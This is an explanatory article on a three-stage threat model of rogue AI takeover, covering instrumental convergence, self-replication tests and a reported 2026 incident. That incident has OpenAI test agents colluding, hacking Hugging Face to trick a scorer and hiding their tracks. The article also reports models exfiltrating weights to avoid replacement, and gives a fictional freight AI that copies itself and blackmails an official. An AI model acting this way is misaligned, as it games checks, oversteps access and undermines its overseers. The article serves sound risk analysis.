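# A three-stage model of how a rogue AI could disempower humanity

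## The three stages and the ideas behind them

Researchers use the term "AI takeover" for a future in which one or more artificial intelligence systems take control of human affairs away from people. Many short accounts of how this might happen describe the same three stages, beginning with a rogue AI. This is an AI system that its developers and users cannot readily stop and that acts on goals they did not intend. In the first stage, it makes plans and gathers resources. In the second, it gains influence over society by shaping opinion, bribing people and hacking. In the third, humanity has no power over its own future. This three-stage sketch condenses many longer accounts and has no single author.

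In the planning and resource stage, the system works out a course of action and, without authorisation, gains computing power, money, running copies of itself or access to other systems. The influence stage begins once the system can change what people or institutions do, by persuasion, payment, threat or control of the systems they depend on. Disempowerment, the third stage, is humanity's loss of effective control over its future, which can happen without anyone dying. It is lasting if no realistic way to regain control remains.

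An invented example illustrates all three stages. A freight company tells an AI system to keep delivery times as short as possible over the next five years. The system can run code, sign small contracts and send email. While planning, it finds a memo about replacing it in the spring, and in every forecast it runs, the replacement makes deliveries slower. So it rents servers on the company's cloud account under the name of a defunct project and copies itself there. The copies earn money by writing software for clients who believe they have hired a small firm in Tallinn.

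Over the next two years, that money pays for favorable coverage in the trade press and then for lobbyists. A port official who objects to automated scheduling stops objecting after she receives a copy of her private messages. Ports, fuel depots and supermarkets hand their scheduling to firms that the copies run, because those firms are cheap and good. Eventually a government finds out and orders a shutdown. Food deliveries stop within two days, the government withdraws the order, and the ministers who gave it lose the next election. People still vote and go to work, but they can no longer make any decision that conflicts with the scheduling system's goal.

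The scenario is easy to write because it assumes that nobody checks the cloud computing bills. A bank, an auditor or a rival AI system might stop the AI at almost every step, and how seriously to take the scenario depends on how often they would.

### The terms

In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that "could" act with catastrophic results for much of humanity, so a system can meet the definition without having hurt anyone. The definition is broader than the three-stage model, which deals with systems that act in ways their builders did not want. It also includes systems that a murderous person builds on purpose, which Bengio considered the fastest route to a rogue AI.

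Such a system is usually called misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. Taken literally, this definition covers even very small differences. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that it would include a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much. A dangerous system would have to differ much more from what people intend. It might give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to some other goal that progress on it outweighed any harm to people. Thorstad also notes that writers disagree about whether misalignment lies in a system's goals or in its behaviour.

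An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Philosophers often use a stricter definition. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes an agent, roughly, as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model on its own barely meets this definition, but it comes much closer once a surrounding program gives it an objective, carries out its plan and feeds the results back.

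A threat model describes the causal steps that could lead to a particular harm. *Threat Model Literature Review* splits each of several threat models into a development model, which explains how people come to build the dangerous system, and a risk model, which explains how that system then does the damage. The three-stage sketch is only a risk model.

### Why almost any goal might lead to seeking power

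The freight company's instructions didn't mention servers or money. The standard explanation of how such aims could arise anyway is instrumental convergence, an idea that goes back to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps to achieve a further goal. Some instrumental goals help with nearly everything, so agents with very different final goals may converge on them.

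Staying in operation is the plainest example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An AI could therefore resist shutdown without any fear of death or survival instinct, because shutdown would stop it from fetching the coffee. The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal itself. Tarsney gives the example of an agent built to make as many paperclips as possible. If its owners rewrite it to make as few as possible, the world will probably end up with fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the rewrite. Money, information and computing power also help an agent achieve its goal, and Tarsney groups all of these under power.

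A simple calculation shows why an agent's particular goal matters so little to whether it has reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and later choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goals, we have to treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three in four chance that the agent does best by staying on. If a running agent could choose among 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 in 100.

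Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021. A reward function is a rule that scores how well an agent is doing, and they defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of these functions. They showed that in a wide class of environments, the best policy for a randomly drawn reward function tends to move towards high-power situations.

Tarsney uses randomly drawn goals to represent an outsider's ignorance of a system's actual goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they spend a great deal of money training systems towards goals they like, but Tarsney argues that they may be nearly as ignorant as an outsider when they release a system. High intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"), and it is hard to confirm that training has instilled the right one before the system can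 act on it. Penalising visible power-seeking may not solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that such penalties could end up rewarding discreet power-seeking, because seeking power often produces results that earn reward.

Tarsney defends only part of the argument, and proves that no measure of power that works for most goals can rank every pair of options an agent might face. For example, whether ten million dollars or the trust of a head of state brings more power depends on the agent's goals. The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because such power would let it bring about almost any outcome. This is a problem for the sketch, because instrumental convergence is then most informative near the third stage, when near-total control is within reach, and least informative at the start, when a system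 has to choose among small and dissimilar gains.

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat at a benchmark, according to Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of the research group Redwood Research. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's observation that the agents often worked to make the "swarm" more capable in general, even when this didn't help with their own task. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of capability-building with no particular use in mind. The scale was modest, though, and the aim of the larger scheme was to get a scorer to accept false solutions.

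### The argument, premise by premise

Instrumental convergence is one part of a longer argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the whole into claims about the period up to 2070. Thorstad sets them out in a form that comes down to this:

1. It will become possible, and affordable, to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
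3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects.

The three stages cover only the claims about power-seeking and its growth into full disempowerment. The claims about feasibility, incentives and alignment must be true before the first stage can begin. Whether the result is a catastrophe is a value judgement about the outcome of the last stage.

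Carlsmith later decided that this earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague. The second essay in Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* lists the conditions that must hold before an AI system would seek power in the way the argument requires.

Several of these conditions concern agency. The system must be able to search over plans, choose among them and carry them out. Its behaviour in the case at hand must come from such planning, since a language model may be capable of planning but produce a given output without it. It must follow the plan consistently rather than drop it halfway for something else. Its search must also include a plan that involves going rogue. A system might know too little about the world to find such a plan, or might never consider one.

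Other conditions concern motivation. The system has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough both to gain power and to use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from stolen computing power, but it has no time to get it. Carlsmith expects developers to meet most of these conditions without trying to cause trouble, because an automated employee that can run a company for years has to plan, persist and care about results. The long time horizon is the least certain condition, since plenty of useful work can be done quickly.

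Even a system that meets all these conditions needs going rogue to be the better choice overall, and here Carlsmith thinks the case is much less clear. The essay's illustration is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She puts her chances at 50-50, and success means about $10 million and a life on the run. Her decision depends on how content she is with her present job (satisfaction), how much she wants the pay-out (ambition), how much she dislikes the lying and stealing on the way (inhibition) and how much she dreads failing (failure aversion). If *p* is her chance of success, the comparison can be written roughly like this, with theft the better choice when the left side is larger:

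*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose, for illustration, that her ambition is 10, inhibition 4, failure aversion 8 and satisfaction 1. If her chance of success is 50%, the left side is −1, so she keeps her job. When the chance rises to 95%, the left side is 5.3 and she steals. If her inhibition were 12, she would stay honest even at 95%.

Carlsmith suggests that older writing on AI risk reached its conclusion easily because it imagined a system with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. If takeover is nearly certain to work, failure aversion no longer matters. Inhibition also matters far less, because a system with many routes to power can probably find one it doesn't object to. A slight preference for controlling the world is then enough to motivate a takeover.

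The rogue AI in the three-stage sketch is, almost by definition, weaker than a system that could take over at will, which would not need to blackmail a port official. It can still fail during the first two stages, so all four quantities matter, and we can't conclude that it will try to gain power just because power would be useful to it.

### Must a capable system have such goals?

Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The argument for takeover must therefore show that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that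 power would help them.

One reply is that training may leave out the scruples that hold people back. There are many small cases of training going wrong. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that many of these examples come from very simple systems, while language models show a good grasp of morality. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused for the right reasons.

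That answer is only partly convincing, because a system can know what people object to without being moved by it. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the July 2026 incident tried to tamper with logs, and a current language model could easily explain why that is wrong. Thorstad is much more convincing about degree. Accepting humanity's disempowerment as a consequence of pursuing a goal is far more extreme than cheating at a benchmark, and the incident is no evidence that any system would go that far.

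Bengio grants a similar objection, that misalignment may lead to harm but won't necessarily do so, but adds that a small misalignment can do more damage as the gap in power widens. He compares this to corporations. Society asks a company to maximise profit within the law, as a rough stand-in for providing useful things. A small company can do little to exploit the difference between the two, while a large one can lobby to change the law.

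Capable systems might also lack long-range goals. Bengio thinks the safest kind of AI would have no agency at all, and Carlsmith thinks people could get a large amount of useful work from systems that do not plan coherently or that care only about the short term. If so, intelligent systems need not seek power, and developers have some choice over whether theirs do. But developers are under pressure to make systems more autonomous. Carlsmith observes that AI companies are trying to build good automated employees, and Bengio expects commercial and military rivals to find that more autonomy makes systems stronger.

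### Where the stages come from

The closest precursor to the three-stage model is the takeover scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises in four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed" AI that gets better at helping to improve itself. In the self-improvement phase, the AI becomes the main source of its own progress, which sets off an intelligence explosion. In the covert preparation phase, it forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it has to. In the overt implementation phase, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing the humans at the start to remove opposition.

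Bostrom pairs the phases with six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system with such abilities can go from hidden preparation to open takeover without years of lobbying. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence leads to power so easily. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans dominance over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase that preceded humans had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse.

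The middle of the sketch draws more on *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It lists seven techniques an AI system could use to gain power, in no fixed order because any of them might help with the others. For instance, stolen money can pay for persuasion, and a persuaded employee can hand over a password. The list is based on Carlsmith's report, which is credited in a footnote, so the two should not count as independent support for the sketch.

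*Threat Model Literature Review* summarises Cotra's account, in which a company trains a single model, "Alex", to be competent and to behave in ways that human evaluators judge safe. Alex becomes a creative planner with long-term goals and comes to understand that it is a machine-learning model under evaluation. Its best policy is to appear aligned while humans are in control and to seek power when their control slips.

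| Account | Planning and resources | Influence | Disempowerment | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 8* | Covert preparation | Only as skills: social manipulation, hacking | Overt implementation | A separate influence stage |
| 80,000 Hours | Hacking; gaining financial resources; developing new technology; scaling up its own capabilities | Persuading or coercing humans; gaining broader social influence | Developing destructive capacity | A fixed order |
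| Cotra, in *Threat Model Literature Review* | Long-term planning; good behaviour as a tactic | None | Power-seeking once control slips | The means of gaining influence |

The three-stage model roughly follows Bostrom's order, with Carlsmith's means in the middle, and the two don't fit together neatly. Hacking belongs to two stages because it brings in money as well as control over institutions. Destructive capacity fits poorly under disempowerment because it is a means of causing or threatening that condition. The model omits Bostrom's self-improvement phase.

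### What the sketch takes for granted

*Threat Model Literature Review* identifies one weakness of Carlsmith's 2021 report as the lack of a development model, an explanation of how the AI it describes would come to exist. This criticism applies more strongly to the three-stage sketch, which starts with a misaligned AI that can already plan over long periods and is already free to act. Carlsmith's report at least includes premises about building and deploying the AI.

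People partly control an AI system's freedom to act. Carlsmith distinguishes between preventing rogue behaviour by shaping a system's motivations and by shaping what it can do. He notes that societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. The freight company did neither, since it set a five-year target with no limits on the methods and left its cloud account open.

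A reader who commented on the 80,000 Hours article doubted that a slow takeover would get far. If gathering power takes years, AI systems with other goals will appear in the meantime, and each may see the others as its greatest threat. Carlsmith makes a related point about the first superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human. Somewhat weaker systems will already exist when it arrives, and some of them will have been improving cybersecurity and testing the monitoring around it. But Carlsmith worries that these systems, which are also AI agents, could side with the one they monitor.

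## Planning and gaining resources

Before the freight company's system rented its first server, it read a memo and worked out what the memo meant for its task. It also forecast the effect on delivery times and chose a scheme, which it kept up for two years. An AI system can be good at one of these skills and bad at the others, and researchers measure them in different ways.

### What planning takes

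To understand a memo about itself, a model needs what researchers call situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is, who runs it and what they are doing with it. One simple sign of this is recognising when it is being tested. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for models that underperformed on purpose. It found no model that reasoned openly about doing so, but in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and behaved differently.

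Other experiments have tested how models respond to news about their own future. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2024. In one, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server after researchers told them they would be replaced. In the other, researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would soon be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The researchers supplied the facts both times, so the models only had to draw the conclusion. The AI agents in the July 2026 incident had to find out more for themselves. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), they inferred that the company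 Hugging Face might hold material related to the test they were taking, and broke into its systems.

Forecasting is easier to measure, because people held forecasting contests long before AI systems entered them. The forecasting site Metaculus sets ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Only the best bots are this good, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind.

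The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accuracy. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair, despite the company's commercial interest, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where the human team competed in the same season as the bots. By August 2026, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had dropped an earlier view that the best models could not compete with the best people, though de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

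Forecasters in these contests predict events that they do not influence, such as elections and exchange rates. A rogue AI would mostly need to predict how people would respond to its own actions, such as whether a bank would query a transfer or whether an engineer would look into a server that nobody remembers ordering. Those people may change their behaviour once they suspect something, and a wrong prediction could end the whole scheme. Skill at forecasting elections probably helps a little with such predictions, but the contests don't measure how much.

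The evidence on keeping to a plan comes largely from METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do unaided. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled professionals as they attempted software tasks, then had an AI agent attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can run by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

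The horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, according to a METR figure cited by Air and colleagues, and the test can no longer measure the best models well. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same setup, so the result depended on how the cheating was counted. According to R&D World, Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if every cheating attempt counts as a failure and more than 270 hours if every one counts as a success. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant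 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Success on tidy software tasks may not carry over to a covert scheme. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and the agents it tested did worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

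A 50% success rate is also far too low for a plan in which one mistake might alert the authorities. If ten steps must all work the first time and each has a 50% chance, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about nine times in ten. An agent that can check its work and try again can be much less reliable at each step, so a plan built from reversible steps is far easier than one with several steps that can't be undone.

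### Planning ability without a plan for power

These measurements don't show what a system would plan for. Air and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability to self-replicate (set up a working copy of itself on another machine) from its propensity to try. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts.

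Other researchers, however, have found replication attempts under pressure. In a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models with control of a server cluster tried to replicate when operating conditions became difficult, as Air and colleagues report. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a related test in which an agent has to keep an AI service balanced across machines while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down to reclaim resources. Replication in that test is hard to interpret, because starting more copies of a service is an ordinary way to keep it available. It would be more worrying if the agent put a copy somewhere its operators wouldn't look, or kept copies running after the task was over.

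A more plausible motive at present is excessive effort on an assigned task. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might start running without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers a simple explanation for why a model would grab extra computing power: developers reward models for solving problems aggressively, or at least for convincing people that they have. The agents in the study often cheated on the hardest tasks, in elaborate ways that METR thought people would not consider.

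This explanation doesn't require the AI to want power. It also suggests that the danger depends partly on what people ask the AI to do. Air and colleagues note that the leading companies are training models for longer tasks and more autonomy, the conditions under which instrumental convergence predicts that self-preservation will appear.

### What each resource allows

An AI system can't run without computing power, and the amount it needs depends on the model. Qwen3.6-27B, a small Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, runs on a single data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs a pair of more powerful chips, at $5 to $8 an hour. Air and colleagues, who give these prices, add that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. Extra computing power lets a system run more copies of itself or spend longer on a hard problem.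 Training a better successor would take far more, which would make it harder to hide.

A system with money can rent that computing power openly and pay people to do things that software cannot, such as attending a meeting or signing a lease in person. A cloud company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, so income that looks honest may protect a rogue system better than any technical trick.

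Copies can work in parallel, and they make a system harder to shut down because people have to find every copy instead of switching off one machine. But each additional copy also makes discovery more likely, and a thousand copies of a system that is mediocre at hacking may all fail to breach the same defense because they share the same weaknesses.

Access means the passwords, keys and administrator rights that let a system use someone else's machines. It can replace the other resources for a while. A system that controls a company's cloud account can start servers at the company's expense, run copies of itself on them and read whatever is stored there. But owners can revoke access by changing a password, so a system that relies on it has to keep breaking in or use it to gain more durable resources.

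### Tests of self-replication

In 2024 METR set out the rogue replication threat model. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such agents could pose this threat without being stronger than everyone else, as long as they were hard to get rid of.

The UK AI Security Institute built a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025 to test the parts of this process. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting up a working copy on new hardware and keeping it running. Some tasks involve buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task. Allowing ten attempts makes the model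 look more reliable than it is, because a 7% chance on each attempt is enough for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Real services such as banks may not allow that many attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute tracked 11 of the tasks over a longer period. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The institute thought these systems were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If a sequence had five steps, each with a 60% chance of success and no second attempts, it would work about 8% of the time.

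RepliBench tested the steps separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested them together. They gave an AI agent a single prompt telling it to break into a named server on a closed test network and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B installed a working copy of itself in 33% of runs.

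These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it installed a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. Opus 4 gained full control of the target server in all 36 of its runs but ended with a working copy in only two. It failed at moving the weights and starting the copy, the same late steps that the models had failed at in the institute's tests. Opus 4.6 succeeded more often because it was much better at those steps.

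In a further experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on one rented machine, and it copied itself to three more. The chain ran through Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next server by itself, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The targets were easy, however. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and held login details in a place where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt specified which server to attack and what to do with it. A model can only run on a machine with enough graphics memory, and such machines are still a small share of those on the internet. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with enough memory is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

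Hardware, money or defenders would limit a rogue AI's spread long before copying speed did. A new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant. A population that doubled every hour for ten days would need more machines than there are atoms in the solar system.

Developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Both companies may have had good reasons, but they made these changes while models' measured ability to replicate was rising steeply.

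### Whether copies could pay their own way

A simple model shows what a population of copies would need in order to grow. Suppose that each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run, that a new copy costs *k* dollars to set up, and that defenders remove a fraction *d* of the copies each day. If the copies spend all their profit on more copies, the population's daily growth rate is

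*g* = (*r* − *c*)/*k* − *d*

If *r* = $60, *c* = $50 and *k* = $500, each copy makes a profit of $10 a day, which pays for one fiftieth of a new copy. Without defenders, the population therefore grows by 2% a day. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, 0.693/0.02, or about 35 days. If defenders remove 3% of the copies a day, the population shrinks by 1% a day and halves in about 69 days.

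All the figures below are illustrative.

| Earnings per day | Running cost per day | Set-up cost | Removed per day | Daily growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $50 | $500 | 0% | +2% | Doubles in 35 days |
| $60 | $50 | $500 | 3% | −1% | Halves in 69 days |
| $55 | $50 | $500 | 0% | +1% | Doubles in 69 days |
| $60 | $30 | $500 | 3% | +3% | Doubles in 23 days |
| $100 | $50 | $500 | 3% | +7% | Doubles in 10 days |

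The population grows only if the average copy lasts longer than it takes to pay for a successor. A copy that makes $10 a day takes 50 days to pay for a successor, and if defenders remove 2% of copies a day, the average copy also lasts 50 days. Defenders can therefore win without finding every copy, as long as they find copies quickly enough, although the last few may survive for a long time.

The running cost is the best-supported number. At Air and colleagues' rental prices, the small Qwen models cost $24 to $48 a day to run and the larger one costs $120 to $192. A $50 copy is therefore a small model, and a more capable one would have to earn much more to break even.

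Earnings are the weakest assumption. Tests of simplified money-making tasks provide little evidence about steady income in a real market, and a fall from $60 to $50 a day stops growth completely. The model also keeps earnings per copy constant as the population grows, but thousands of copies selling the same service would compete with one another and with legitimate AI systems that don't need to hide. If customers could get the same work directly from an AI company for a few dollars, they would have little reason to pay a rogue copy $60 for it.

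The removal rate is nearly as doubtful, because the model assumes that each copy survives or is removed independently of the others. A cloud provider that learned to recognise the copies might remove most of them within hours. But copies in the Palisade experiments used many different setups and several methods of sending their weights, which would make them harder to recognise. Many companies also routinely make large transfers of model weights, so the copies' transfers might not stand out.

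A rogue AI could steal money instead of earning a steady income. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. At $50 a day per copy, that would run about 82,000 copies for a year. North Korea's record shows that an actor with few friends and under heavy sanctions can keep stealing on this scale. But its hackers live where foreign police cannot arrest them, and their government has agents abroad and long experience laundering money. Cryptocurrency transactions are public, so investigators can follow stolen coins and ask exchanges to freeze them. A rogue AI would have to find human helpers or pay sellers who accept the coins directly, and it could lose its servers at any time.

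A rogue AI could also steal the computing power itself. Running a copy would then cost it nothing, and its growth would depend on how many suitable machines each copy could seize before defenders removed it. This would make the model's prices irrelevant and the bottleneck that Palisade left untested very important.

*Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional scenario with forecasts, in which the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 running copies by November. About 70% of the copies exist to earn money, which mostly pays for more computing power. At 2% a day, the growth rate in the first example above, ten copies would take about 15 months to reach that number. In the scenario it takes about five months, because people deliberately release many of the copies and give them money to start with. November 2026 has now passed, and the incidents that companies have disclosed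 look quite different, involving agents that were trying to finish tasks inside AI companies.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach

The largest of these incidents began while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit software flaws. The company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and believed the test environment was isolated. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

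METR and Redwood Research later examined the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the tasks the agents discussed there, 93% came from the hardest 22% of the benchmark. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, as the models also concluded. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a seemingly impossible task and a lot of time to spend on it.

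The METR and Redwood investigation found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task without solving it properly, but the scorer might reject answers obtained this way. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data and credentials. They also got into an account at another service and a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, and on 19 July agents gained administrator rights over part of its cloud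 infrastructure. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models, so the direct harm to outsiders seems to have been small.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff decided that the test could continue. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, 12 days after the main attack began, and said so publicly the next day. The median for ordinary companies is ten days.

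People disputed the word "rogue" almost at once. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward, who rejected the word because, in his view, the system did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had formed malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

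Hobbhahn's argument is stronger, because people routinely give instructions without listing every crime to avoid in following them. A stricter meaning of "rogue", which also requires that people cannot readily stop the system, is harder to apply because OpenAI did not know about the attack for most of those 12 days and so did not try to stop it.

Others doubted that the episode deserved so much alarm. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun notes that stories about dangerous models also signal to investors that the models are powerful, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics were not surprised by the outcome, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards. These points concern how OpenAI presented the breach, but the servers were still compromised, as Hugging Face had reported before OpenAI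 came forward.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while". The public may hear about only some of these incidents, because laws in California and New York require companies to report one only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

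### Whether cheating on a test counts as the first stage

If the first stage requires only planning and unauthorised resources, the July agents reached it. They worked out a course of action and gained access to machines they had no right to use. They also divided up the work, and one agent often coordinated it and assigned the job of concealment. A security team would treat an intruder with administrator rights as an emergency, whatever the reason for the intrusion.

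In the three-stage model, though, a system gathers resources to use later on people. The July agents were only trying to get a high test score. Neither Forlini's account nor Axios's mentions agents earning money or copying their own weights to an outside machine. Once the agents had a high score, they would have had no further use for Hugging Face's servers. The best evidence against this reading is that Cotra, one of the investigators, noticed an effort to strengthen the whole swarm. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

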